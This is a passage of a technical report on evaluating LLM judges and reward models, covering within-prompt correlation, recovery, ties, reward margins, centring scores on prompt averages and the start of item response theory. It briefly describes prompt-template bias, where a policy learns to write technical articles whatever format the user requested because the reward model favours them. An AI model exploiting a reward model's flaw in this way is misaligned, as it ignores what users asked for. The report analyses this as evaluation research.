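Scoring answers against a baseline answer removes the prompt effect, but the result still depends on whether the scorer can tell better answers from worse ones. Researchers often check this by having the scorer grade many answers with trusted labels, such as human ratings, and correlating the scores with the labels. But if some prompts get mostly good answers and others get mostly poor ones, a scorer that recognises only the type of prompt will agree well with the labels, even though it can't tell which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

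### Prompt means and remainders

Let S(x, i) be the scorer's score for answer i to prompt x, and O(x, i) the answer's reference label. Each can be split into the average for the prompt and a remainder:

S(x, i) = S̄(x) + u(x, i)

O(x, i) = Ō(x) + v(x, i)

The overall correlation compares S with O across all answers to all prompts. The within-prompt correlation compares only the remainders, u with v. If B(S) and B(O) are the between-prompt shares, the fractions of the variance in scores and labels that come from the prompt means, then

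r(overall) = √(B(S) × B(O)) × r(means) + √((1 − B(S)) × (1 − B(O))) × r(within),

where r(means) is the correlation between S̄ and Ō. When both between-prompt shares are large, the second term hardly matters.

Two further measures describe what happens when someone uses the scorer to pick one answer per prompt. Top-1 accuracy is how often the answer with the highest score also has the highest label, with ties broken at random. Recovery is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the scorer obtains:

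recovery = (chosen − random) / (best − random),

where each term is an average label: of the answers the scorer chose, of answers picked at random, and of the best answers available. Recovery is 100% for perfect choices, 0% for random ones and negative for choices worse than random.

In this invented example, a judge grades two answers to each of three prompts.

| Prompt | True quality | Judge's scores |
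|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3 |

The judge picks the worse answer every time, so its within-prompt correlation is −1 and its top-1 accuracy is 0%. Its choices average 0.50, random ones 0.55 and the best ones 0.60, so recovery is −100%. But its prompt means are exactly right and account for 96% of the variance, so the overall correlation is 0.96 − 0.04 = 0.92. A judge that gave both answers the prompt's average would reach 0.98 without distinguishing between them.

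The overall correlation is so insensitive because it mostly reflects comparisons between answers to different prompts. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) prove in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* that correlating two sets of scores gives the same result as correlating the differences between all pairs of scores within each set. With 5,000 prompts and four answers to each, only 0.015% of those pairs are for the same prompt.

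A scorer without access to the answers can still achieve a respectable overall correlation with human ratings. *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024) introduced "sentinel" scorers, which deliberately lack information needed to judge a translation properly. One of them receives only the original sentence. On English-to-German translations from a 2024 competition, DiIanni and Deutsch found that its overall correlation was 0.262, which placed it 13th of 26 scorers, ahead of established ones such as BERTScore (0.201) and BLEU (0.149). It had presumably learned which sentences are hard to translate, but it gave every translation of a sentence the same score, so its within-prompt correlation was zero.

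Some researchers compute a separate correlation for each prompt and average the results. This is unreliable when each prompt has few answers, because one trivial flaw among otherwise perfect answers becomes an extreme outlier. Computing one correlation over the baseline-subtracted scores from all prompts reduces the problem.

### Landesberg's study

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the difference on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. Each prompt had four candidate answers: two from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a 405B Llama model. The judge, GPT-5, graded each answer separately on a scale from 0 to 100.

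The overall correlation with the reference labels was 0.47, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Top-1 accuracy was 31.6%, where random choice would give about 25%, and recovery was 21.0%, with a 95% interval from 18.9% to 23.3%. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. By the formula above, the prompt means contributed about 0.41 to the overall correlation and the remainders 0.06. A judge with the same variance shares that could not separate answers to the same prompt would still have reached an overall correlation of about 0.41.

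The overall and within-prompt correlations were closer (0.38 and 0.30) on 512 maths problems, where only 30% of the variance in the labels came from differences between prompts.

Landesberg then tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 Arena prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
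| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

For every judge, recovery was within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation. A close match is expected in theory. If scores and labels are normally distributed without ties, the highest-scoring of four answers averages about 1.03 standard deviations above its prompt's mean score. With a within-prompt correlation of ρ, its expected label is 1.03ρ standard deviations above the mean label. The best answer's label averages 1.03 standard deviations above that mean, so recovery is 1.03ρ/1.03 = ρ. This rule is only approximate. In a pilot with 24 prompts and four answers from a single model, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 but recovery was 2.2%, although the estimate is very uncertain with so few prompts.

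Recalibrating scores can improve the overall correlation without improving any choices. Landesberg fitted a rising curve from each judge's scores to the labels. This raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but changed recovery by −0.3 percentage points, because a curve that only rises can't put a lower-scored answer ahead of a higher-scored one.

The choice of candidates also affects these measures. The dataset contained a deliberately bad answer to each prompt. Including it raised the main judge's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, but the judge was no better at separating the four serious candidates. A test that includes obviously bad answers therefore gives little evidence of how well a judge will choose between good ones.

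#### Where the labels came from

Landesberg used the reference labels as supplied with the dataset. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which describes the original benchmark, reports that these labels are GPT-5 scores, not human votes. The two papers name the same version of GPT-5, one as the judge and the other as the source of the labels. If both descriptions are right, the main experiment compared GPT-5 scores with other GPT-5 scores, which makes a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 surprisingly low. In a separate 40-prompt pilot, GPT-5 had a recovery of 79.8% when grading answers one at a time.

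The 21% is therefore weak evidence about how well GPT-5 can judge. It still shows how much the two correlations can differ on real answers, whichever model produced the scores. GPT-5.2 is also closely related to the model that wrote the labels, which may partly explain its high figures.

### How much do ties matter?

A judge can't choose between answers that it gives the same score. In the main experiment, 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had equal judge scores, but only 16.1% had equal labels. In a 500-prompt subsample, at least two answers shared the top score on 99% of prompts. When the judge did score two answers differently, it agreed with the labels 67.6% of the time. Counting ties as coin flips lowers that to 55.2%.

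The ties are more likely to come from scores clustering on a few values than from the judge's coarse scale, which is Landesberg's explanation. The judge used only about 20 different values, but Landesberg's simulation suggests that 20 are nearly enough, since recovery was 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with five. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, examined 480 labelled answers from a public sample of the original benchmark, in which GPT-4.1-nano was the judge. The judge gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of them. With scores this concentrated, at least 37% of randomly chosen pairs will tie, however fine the scale is.

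Leaving ties out of the accuracy figure can make a judge look much better than it is. Sood compared 49 pairs of answers to the same prompts and found that the judge was right in 84.6% of the 26 pairs it did not score as ties. It was right in all 18 of those pairs that included a deliberately bad answer, and in four of the other eight.

Ties are also common with other judges. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), Girrbach, Su and colleagues had 12 judges grade pairs of answers to 5,000 prompts, with GPT-4's preferences as the labels. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs, equal in 42.5% and lower in 7.4%. A ten-point scale reduced ties to 27.1% but increased the share of pairs in the wrong order to 11.7%.

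One remedy is to use the probabilities behind the score instead of the single number that the judge prints. If p(k) is the probability the judge assigns to the score k, the weighted score is

Σ k × p(k).

Suppose a judge gives one answer an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4, and another answer an 8 with probability 0.8 and a 9 with probability 0.2. The most likely score is 8 for both, but weighting each score by its probability gives 8.4 and 8.2. In tests by Girrbach and colleagues, weighted scores raised average accuracy by up to five percentage points compared with a ten-point scale with ties broken at random. The method requires access to the judge's probabilities. It failed with Prometheus, a model trained specifically for judging, which did not follow the required prompt.

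Breaking ties doesn't necessarily produce good choices. When Landesberg averaged five scores per answer, the share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Some ties are correct, since two answers from the same model may be equally good. *Ties Matter* (2023) therefore proposes an accuracy measure that gives a scorer credit for ties that also appear in the human ratings.

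### Asking the judge to compare two answers

Landesberg also tested whether GPT-5 could tell answers apart when it saw them side by side. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs, choosing A, B or a tie for each, and Landesberg compared these choices with the separate scores for the same pairs.

| Method | Ties | Agreement, counting ties as half | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
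| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

The scores had tied on 3,662 pairs for which the labels contained a preference. Direct comparison produced a decision on 97.9% of these and was right 78.5% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 66.3% on pairs with close labels to 94.1% on pairs with labels far apart. The judge could therefore provide much of the information missing from the scores, at least when the labels also came from GPT-5.

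The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy controls, each with a deliberately bad answer, and these controls inflate the recovery figures. Choosing between two answers is also easier than choosing among four, where the evidence is mixed. In one analysis of 3,741 prompts, combining the available comparisons raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons that four answers require.

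When Landesberg ran all six, separate scores performed better. On 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini recovered 26.2% with separate scores and 12.3% with comparisons. On the 40 prompts in the GPT-5 pilot, the figures were 79.8% and 68.6%. The comparisons also used at least twice as many tokens. These samples are too small to show that comparisons are worse, but the results are a good reason to test the exact procedure before relying on it. Position bias and circular preferences, which Xu and colleagues found in comparisons against a baseline, could also make it harder to pick one winner from six verdicts.

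### Why reward margins are not comparable

Reward models usually produce continuous scores, so exact ties are rare. A larger average margin, the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the rejected one, does not necessarily mean that a reward model discriminates better. The following example uses two invented reward models.

| Reward model | Correct pairs | Incorrect pairs | Average margin |
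|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95%, each by 0.2 | 5%, each by 0.1 | 0.185 |
| Second | 60%, each by 6 | 40%, each by 4 | 2.0 |

The second model's average margin is more than ten times the first's, although it makes eight times as many mistakes. Multiplying all of the first model's scores by 100 would raise its average margin to 18.5 without changing any of its choices.

*Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) uses average margins only to describe results within one reward model. To compare models, it uses accuracy or, where no answer is correct, the log-odds of preferring one kind of answer to another. Rescaling a model's scores changes its average margin but not these two measures. If a reward model prefers the first kind of answer in 60% of pairs, the log-odds are ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41, whether its typical margin is 0.2 or 20.

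Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a margin of 2 points is meant to indicate that the higher-scoring answer would be preferred 88% of the time. But an overconfident model gives larger margins than its accuracy justifies, and other training methods may use different units. An analyst who needs to use the size of the margins can divide them by the standard deviation of the same model's within-prompt remainders. Dividing by the overall standard deviation would shrink the margins of any model whose scores vary widely between prompts.

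### Ranking whole models

A scorer that chooses badly between individual answers may still rank models well, because random errors largely cancel when averaged over thousands of prompts. For example, Landesberg tested GPT-4.1-nano against labels from GPT-5.2 and found a within-prompt correlation of 0.29 and a recovery of only 2%. But when Landesberg and Narayan averaged its scores for each of five policies, 90.9% of the policy pairs were in the same order as in GPT-5's labels. Four of the ten pairs are easy because they include the deliberately bad policy.

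Errors that consistently favour one policy do not cancel. To look for them, Landesberg and Narayan use labelled answers from one policy to fit a curve that predicts the label from the judge's score. They then check whether its predictions are right on average for each of the other policies. The predictions for the bad policy were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. That policy still came last, but an error that large would reverse the order of two closely matched policies. Landesberg and Narayan recommend labelling about 50 to 200 answers per policy for this check.

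Human labels can also correct a biased scorer. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, estimate the quality gap between two systems from a small set of prompts with human ratings and a large set with only automatic scores. Let H be the difference between the two systems' human ratings on a prompt, and F the difference between their automatic scores. The estimate is

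gap = λ × (average F without human ratings) + (average of H − λF with human ratings),

where λ sets how much weight the automatic scores receive. For any fixed λ, the second part removes the scorer's bias on average. If automatic scores are plentiful and λ is well chosen, the scorer reduces the number of human ratings needed by the square of the correlation between H and F. A correlation of 0.63 saves about 40% of the ratings, and one of 0.27 saves only 7%.

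This figure measures how useful a scorer is alongside human ratings, not whether the scorer's own ranking is right. Adding a full point to the scorer's ratings of every answer from one system doesn't change the correlation between H and F, and a negative correlation saves as many human ratings as a positive one of the same size.

The most direct check is to compare the scorer's ranking of models with a human ranking, but this provides little evidence when there are only a few models. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on nine systems. Two judges each ordered 2 of the 36 pairs differently from the human votes (Kendall's τ = 0.889), two others each differed on 6 pairs (τ = 0.667), and the last differed on 15 (τ = 0.167). Yet all five values were consistent with a simulation in which each judge's errors were random. With nine systems, τ alone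 can't distinguish random errors from systematic ones, although the study's separate analysis by model provider can.

Adding systems helps only if they are hard to separate. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that a wide range of good and bad systems can raise the rank correlation even if the judge can't tell the best ones apart.

### Which figures to report

For choosing one answer to a prompt, the essential figures are top-1 accuracy, with the chance level beside it, and recovery. The within-prompt correlation and the tie rate help to explain them. All four should come from candidates like those the scorer will face in use, and in the same number. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole prompts, because answers to the same prompt are not independent. Tests of this kind can predict practical results: across the reward models in *RewardBench 2*, the benchmark score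 had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on other tasks when each reward model picked the answer to submit. (Selecting the best answers from a pool that spans many prompts is a different use, and depends on the prompt means as well.)

For ranking whole models, a report should give the number of model pairs the scorer puts in the wrong order, both overall and among the closest competitors. It should also give the scorer's average error for each model, with a confidence interval. If human ratings will supplement the scores, the report should include the squared correlation between same-prompt differences. For either use, the overall correlation is worth reporting only alongside the between-prompt shares and the within-prompt correlation.

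## Subtracting a prompt's average from reward-model scores

A reward model's score depends partly on the answer and partly on how highly the model scores answers to that prompt in general. An analyst can estimate the prompt's average score from a set of reference answers and subtract it to get a prompt-centred score. This resembles scoring against a baseline answer, but with an average in place of a single answer. Subtracting the average corrects a distortion if averages differ because the reward model uses its scale inconsistently across prompts, but it discards information if they reflect real differences in quality.

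### How to centre a score

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Have one or more reference models answer every prompt several times, and keep these answers separate from the ones under test.
2. Score the reference answers with the same reward model.
3. Average the scores for each prompt. This is the estimate of base-rate quality, q(x).
4. Subtract q(x) from the score of every answer under test.

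Suppose an answer to a legal question scores 3 and its reference answers average 2, while a poem scores 6 and its reference answers average 7. The centred scores are +1 and −1, so the legal answer now ranks above the poem. That ranking is right if the reward model scores legal answers too low. But if the reference models write good poems and bad legal advice, the legal answer may only be better than other bad answers, and the poem is still the better answer.

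Leave-one-out centring needs no extra answers. It subtracts the average score of the other answers to the same prompt. If a prompt has n answers with scores r(i) and average r̄, then

r(i) − average of the others = n/(n − 1) × (r(i) − r̄).

The factor n/(n − 1) is 2 for two answers and 1.33 for four. When prompts have different numbers of answers, the factor makes scores more extreme for prompts with few answers.

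Partial centring subtracts λ × q(x), where λ lies between 0 (no centring) and 1 (full centring). The analyst finds the λ that works best on some labelled prompts and applies it to the rest.

Shrunken centring allows for error in q(x) by pulling each estimate towards the average over all prompts, μ. It subtracts

μ + B × (q(x) − μ), with B = τ² / (τ² + s²/m),

where τ² is the variance of the true prompt averages, s² is the variance among reference answers to one prompt, and m is the number of reference answers. If τ² is 1 and s² is 0.5, B is 0.67 with one reference answer and 0.96 with twelve.

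All of these versions keep the answers to a single prompt in the same order, although leave-one-out centring widens the gaps between their scores. The versions matter when someone compares scores across prompts, for example to filter a pool of answers.

### The case for subtraction

The idea can be used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to write answers that a reward model scores highly. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled answers from the policy before training, averaged the scores for each prompt, and subtracted that average from the reward during training.

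If answers to one prompt score around 9 and answers to another around 2, raw rewards reinforce a mediocre 8.5 more strongly than an excellent 3. After subtraction, the first answer gets −0.5 and the second +1. The best possible policy is the same either way, but the training signal is less noisy. (The usual algorithm, PPO, already trains a second network to predict rewards, which does part of the same job.)

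On four test sets, Shen and colleagues compared the resulting policies with ones trained by ordinary PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate of the policies trained with subtraction exceeded their loss rate by 7 to 27 percentage points. The margin was 6 to 28 points when human annotators settled the cases where GPT-4 declared a tie or gave inconsistent verdicts. These results support subtraction as a training aid, but they don't show that centred scores measure quality better.

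*Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more harmful kind of offset, called prompt-template bias. Suppose that in the training data, every response to a request for a technical article is a technical article, and every response to a request for an advertisement is an advertisement. The Bradley–Terry loss then never compares an article with an advertisement, so it doesn't prevent the reward model from scoring all articles higher. If the policy later writes an article when the user asked for an advertisement, the article may get a higher reward than an advertisement would, and the policy learns to write articles whatever the request. In one example, the prompt asked for an advertisement for healthy eating, but an ordinary reward model scored an advertisement at −3.15 and a technical article on the same theme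 at −3.01.

Their remedy adds a second output to the reward model, C(x), which sees only the prompt and predicts the average score of its answers. During training, the loss includes the penalty

(r(x, preferred) − C(x))² + (r(x, rejected) − C(x))².

The method subtracts C(x) from the reward during reinforcement learning. With it, the advertisement scored −4.19 and the article −5.76, so they were now in the correct order.

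The subtraction can't have caused that reversal, because C(x) is the same for both answers. The reward model must have changed during training with the penalty. If C(x) equals the average of the two scores, the penalty is half the squared margin between them, so it also penalizes separating good answers from bad ones.

The results were mixed. With Llama 2 7B as the policy, the method raised the score on DROP, a reading test, from 29.5 to 31.6, but lowered the average on MT-Bench from 3.09 to 2.98. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary chat comparisons fell from 89.7% to 74.0%. A version that also corrected for answer length reached 3.67 on MT-Bench and 88.2% on chat comparisons. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints reduce the reward model's accuracy. Their benchmarks don't directly test whether the policy writes in the requested format, so the evidence on this comes mainly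 from individual examples and average scores by format.

### Selecting answers from a pool

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested centring in a different task, selecting the best answers from a pool that covers many prompts. Their protocol, Poolwise, keeps the highest-scoring 30% of answers and measures their average quality with separate labels. They used three pools.

| Pool | Prompts | Answers per prompt | Answers kept | Measure of quality |
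|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 378 | 4 | 454 | One annotator's helpfulness rating, 0 to 4 |
| RoSE | 500 news articles to summarise | 8 | 1,200 | Share of key facts covered, 0 to 1 |
| IFEval | 541 | 6 | 974 | Whether the answer passes a program's check |

The main scorers were six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on preference pairs and three on ratings. Two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote the reference answers, twelve per prompt for HelpSteer and RoSE and six per prompt for IFEval.

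On HelpSteer, randomly selected answers would have an average human rating of 2.83, and answers selected by the human ratings would average 3.73. Answers selected by the reward models' raw scores averaged 3.20 to 3.33. Centring the scores on each prompt's average lowered the selected answers' average rating for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, although it didn't change the order of answers to the same prompt.

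| Reward model | Share of selection replaced | Average rating of answers added | Average rating of answers removed | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Tulu 3 | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| URM | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
| DPA | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

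The last column is the share replaced times the difference between the two averages. For Skywork V2, that is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33, a loss of about three-quarters of its advantage over random selection. DPA lost about a seventh of its advantage. With only 378 prompts, the estimated losses are imprecise (the 95% interval for Skywork V2's loss runs from 0.23 to 0.43), but all six intervals exclude zero.

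Subtracting each prompt's average score shifted the selection from prompts with good answers towards prompts with poor ones. Depending on the reward model, 29 to 102 fewer of the 454 selected answers came from the third of prompts with the best-rated answers, and 28 to 91 more came from the third with the worst-rated answers. Even a mediocre answer gets a high centred score if the other answers to the same prompt are much worse.

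In this pool, the number of answers taken from each prompt mattered far more than which answers were taken. Using the human ratings to set that number, while keeping each reward model's order within prompts, would have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points over raw selection. Also correcting the order within prompts would have added only 0.04 to 0.06 points. No real method could be expected to gain as much as 0.36 to 0.48 points, because part of that gain comes from fitting chance errors in a single annotator's ratings.

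#### Other versions and other scorers

The alternative versions of centring did not solve the problem. Leave-one-out centring led to a loss of 0.14 to 0.21 points. Shrunken centring led to a loss of 0.04 to 0.31, about as much as full centring, because B was between 0.96 and 0.98. For partial centring, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose λ on one half of the prompts and applied it to the other. The best λ on the labelled data was 0, meaning no centring, in every case but one, where it was 0.1.

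Part of the loss comes from error in the estimated averages. Subtracting the score of one other answer to the prompt led to a loss of 0.19 to 0.30 points, and subtracting the average of three led to a loss of 0.14 to 0.21. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of answers still gives a loss of 0.10 to 0.17, so better estimates would reduce the loss but would not make centring worthwhile here.

Centring also lowered the quality of the selection when the scores came from judges instead of reward models, by 0.10 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.22 points for Claude Haiku 5.5. Each judge's score for an answer was the average of ten ratings.

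On RoSE, centring lowered the share of key facts covered for five of the six reward models, by up to 0.052, and four of these losses were statistically clear. ArmoRM showed no detectable change, with a gain of 0.003 and an interval from −0.007 to +0.015. On IFEval, centring lowered the pass rate of the selected answers by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models.

IFEval also shows how much a prompt's average can help a scorer. Every answer passed on 218 prompts, giving 1,308 answers for a selection of 974. A scorer that ranked these answers first could fill the whole selection with correct answers, even if it could not tell two answers to the same prompt apart. Centring the scores on each prompt's average removes this advantage.

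#### How much information the averages carry

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also fitted several formulas for predicting helpfulness on half of the HelpSteer prompts and used them to select answers from the other half. For the two Skywork models, answers selected using only prompt-level information had average ratings of 3.05 and 3.15, compared with 2.94 and 2.95 for answers selected using only centred scores. Centred scores did better than prompt-level information for the other four models, but raw scores did better than both for all six. A formula with separate weights for the prompt average and the centred score did no better than the raw scores, which suggests that the raw scores already combined the two about as well as this method could.

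The useful information in a prompt's average score depends on the reward model receiving the prompt. When a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." replaced every prompt, the scores still clustered by original prompt, presumably because answers to the same prompt share a topic and style. But the correlation between prompts' average scores and their average human ratings fell from 0.40–0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15.

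#### Who writes the reference answers

The results also depend on the reference models. With six answers from Qwen alone, the selected answers were rated 0.03 to 0.09 points lower than with the original twelve. With six answers from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, the loss relative to raw scores shrank to between 0.02 and 0.26, and for DPA it was no longer statistically clear.

A reference average therefore reflects how well particular models, writing in their own style, answer a prompt. The original reference answers had a median length of 145 words for Qwen and 169 for Llama, compared with 60 for the HelpSteer answers under test. If a reward model rewards length more on some prompts than on others, subtracting the average score of these longer answers adds a new distortion.

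### Training a reward model on prompt averages

Instead of removing a prompt's average after training, researchers can train the reward model to get the average right. Regression on ratings penalises errors in both the spacing of a prompt's answers and their average. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski changed only the penalty on the average. They trained one version of the reward model on the correct average rating for each prompt, another on averages shuffled between prompts, and a third with no penalty for the average. The shuffled version is a useful control because its target averages have the same spread as the correct ones but are assigned to the wrong prompts.

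They trained each version five times at two sizes, using four rated answers to each of 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. They then tested it on 1,123 other prompts. Random selection would give an average rating of 2.85.

| Training target for the average | Rating of selected answers, 1.7B | Within-prompt accuracy, 1.7B | Rating of selected answers, 0.6B | Within-prompt accuracy, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
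| Correct | 3.35 | 75.3% | 3.30 | 73.4% |
| Shuffled | 3.23 | 74.7% | 3.18 | 73.7% |
| None | 3.23 | 76.1% | 3.20 | 74.2% |

The version with correct averages selected better answers in every matched pair of training runs, by about 0.10 to 0.12 points on average. Yet the version without an average target had the highest within-prompt accuracy at both sizes, so choosing a reward model by that measure would have meant picking the wrong one for this task. Its lead over the version with correct averages was only 0.8 percentage points, so the result doesn't show that good ranking within prompts harms selection.

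A second experiment used 6,667 preference pairs from HelpSteer2, a later dataset, and tested the models on the 378 HelpSteer prompts. In pooled selection with the 1.7B model, the selected answers averaged 3.22 with correct averages, 3.14 with shuffled ones, 3.16 with no average target, and 3.04 with Bradley–Terry training. The version with correct averages also had higher within-prompt accuracy than the others, so part of its advantage could come from better ranking. But when each version chose the best of four answers to one prompt, the correct-average version led the shuffled one by only 0.02 points, which could be due to chance. Most of its 0.08-point lead in pooled selection therefore seems to come from comparisons across prompts.

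The weights of two of the 1.7B versions were lost after scoring, so nobody can regenerate their scores. Retrained models put the three regression versions in the same order.

### What a high between-prompt share means

On HelpSteer2's validation prompts, differences between prompts account for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six reward models' scores. For human ratings of the same answers, the estimated share is −1%, which is zero within the margin of error. The between-prompt share alone can't establish that the reward models mostly grade the prompt.

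One reason is that the share depends on the spacing of the scale. Suppose a scorer gives 1 and 2 to the answers to one prompt and 3 and 4 to the answers to another. The between-prompt share is 80%. If the top score becomes 10 instead of 4, the share falls to 50%, but the order of the answers doesn't change, so any selection of the top answers stays the same.

Noise in human ratings also lowers the human share. An annotator's random errors add to the differences between answers to one prompt, while a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. On HelpSteer, the human share was 26%, and correcting for plausible levels of rating error raises it to between 32% and 55%. The shares for 18 reward models and judges ranged from 45% to 65%.

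Comparing variance in rating points is more informative than comparing shares. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski converted each reward model's scores into predicted helpfulness ratings. On HelpSteer, the variance between prompts was then 0.09 to 0.16 for the reward models and 0.22 for people. By this measure, the reward models varied less between prompts than people did, even though their shares were higher.

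On HelpSteer2, the converted scores still varied between prompts, by 0.13 to 0.19, while the human ratings showed no such variation. This excess is harder to explain without bias, which may account for some of it. But the two datasets differ in their answers, annotators and rating procedures, and the study can't separate these causes. HelpSteer2's annotators rated the answers to a prompt one after another, so they may have judged each partly against the other.

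Centring lowered the average rating of the answers selected on HelpSteer2 for all six reward models, by 0.01 to 0.24 points, whereas it should have improved selection if the excess were pure bias. The baseline was the one other answer to each prompt. A single answer is a noisy baseline, so a better one might have done less damage. Centring did reduce the share of selected answers rated below the alternative, from 21–27% to 10–18%. It suits someone who wants answers that beat the alternatives to the same prompt, rather than the best answers in the pool.

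### Comparing policies and training on the selected answers

Centring is more promising for the confounding described at the start of the report, where the aim is to remove differences between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had five small policies answer different subsets of prompts, such as long ones, short ones or ones on certain topics. They repeated this with 20 different assignments. The ranking by raw average scores differed from the ranking on all the prompts in 0 to 12 of the 20 assignments, depending on the reward model.

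Centring brought the rankings slightly closer to a 70-billion-parameter judge's ranking on all the prompts. Kendall's τ rose by 0 to 0.10, and all the intervals include zero. With five policies, a rise of 0.10 means that on average half a pair more was ranked in the judge's order. The test therefore doesn't establish a benefit, but five policies are too few to rule one out.

They also checked whether selecting training data by raw or centred scores affects the trained model. Only 30% of the answers in the two selections combined appeared in both. But policies trained on either selection won just 50–51% of comparisons against the untrained base model, and neither clearly beat the other.

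This does not show that the selections are equally useful for training. Neither selection noticeably improved the base model, and the two judges were unreliable, changing their verdicts on most prompts when the answers swapped places. The evidence that raw scores select better answers is much stronger than any evidence that training on those answers produces a better policy.

### Learning or predicting the prompt's level

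Another approach is to train on labels that are meant to be comparable across prompts. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used real conversations between people and chatbots. A language model read each user's next message and classified the reaction to the previous answer on a scale from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. After removing unclear cases, they had 186,000 answers with labels from 1 to 4. Their reward model estimates the probability that the label y exceeds each level, and its score is

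1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3).

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7. This method uses the order of the labels without assuming they are equally far apart.

To test comparisons across prompts, Peng and colleagues measured how often an answer that pleased its user scored higher than an answer that displeased a different user. On 948 held-out examples, WildReward did considerably better than reward models trained on preference pairs. The test favours WildReward, though, because the test labels came from the same kind of conversations and almost the same labelling procedure as WildReward's training data.

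In the HelpSteer test, the answers selected using WildReward's raw scores had an average rating of 3.24, within the range for the six main reward models. Centring the scores lowered this average by 0.165 points. Training for comparability across prompts therefore gave WildReward no clear advantage in selecting answers in this test.

Absolute labels can also teach a reward model to score answers to a whole class of prompts too high or too low. Users often reacted badly when a chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request, so proper refusals were often labeled as poor answers. Peng and colleagues corrected 572 such labels. In the smaller version of WildReward, this raised accuracy from 28.5% to 90.4% on prompts that call for a refusal, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless prompts that call for a helpful answer.

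Hasanaliyev and colleagues use the prompt's average instead of removing it. Their method, expected reward prediction, builds a router from the linear predictions described earlier. The router sends each prompt to the policy with the highest predicted reward, minus a penalty for more expensive policies. One reward model scores all the policies, so a prompt offset doesn't affect the choice. Each policy has its own predictor, so adding a policy means training only one more predictor.

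The router earned higher rewards than a simpler rule that sent each prompt to the best policy for its category. This shows that the predictions capture differences between policies as well as between prompts. But the same reward model supplied both the training targets and the final scores, so the result doesn't show that users would prefer the router's answers.

An analyst could also centre scores with such predictions, which would avoid sampling reference answers for every new prompt. However, the predictions explained only about half of the variation between prompts, so subtracting them would leave the other half. Hasanaliyev and colleagues suggest, but did not test, two reasons why a prompt's average is predictable. Reward models are trained on many prompts with few answers each, which may push them towards a single scale for all prompts, or they may learn to give low scores to certain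 answers, such as refusals, whatever the prompt.

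## Item response theory for prompts, policies and judges

Subtracting a prompt's average score corrects for generally high or low scores on that prompt, but doesn't show how well the prompt separates strong models from weak ones. Item response theory estimates the abilities of models and the properties of prompts together. It comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. In its terminology, a test taker is a respondent and a question is an item.

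### The formulas

The simplest version is the Rasch model, which Georg Rasch introduced in 1960. Each respondent has an ability θ, each item has a difficulty b, and

P(success) = σ(θ − b),

where σ is the S-shaped function from the Bradley–Terry loss. A respondent whose ability equals an item's difficulty succeeds half the time. Suppose policy A has ability 1 and policy B has ability 0.

| Prompt difficulty | A's success rate | B's success rate | Gap in points |
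|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95% | 88% | 7 |
| 0 | 73% | 50% | 23 |
| 2 | 27% | 12% | 15 |

A's lead is 1 on the log-odds scale in every row, though it appears to depend on the prompt when measured only in percentages.

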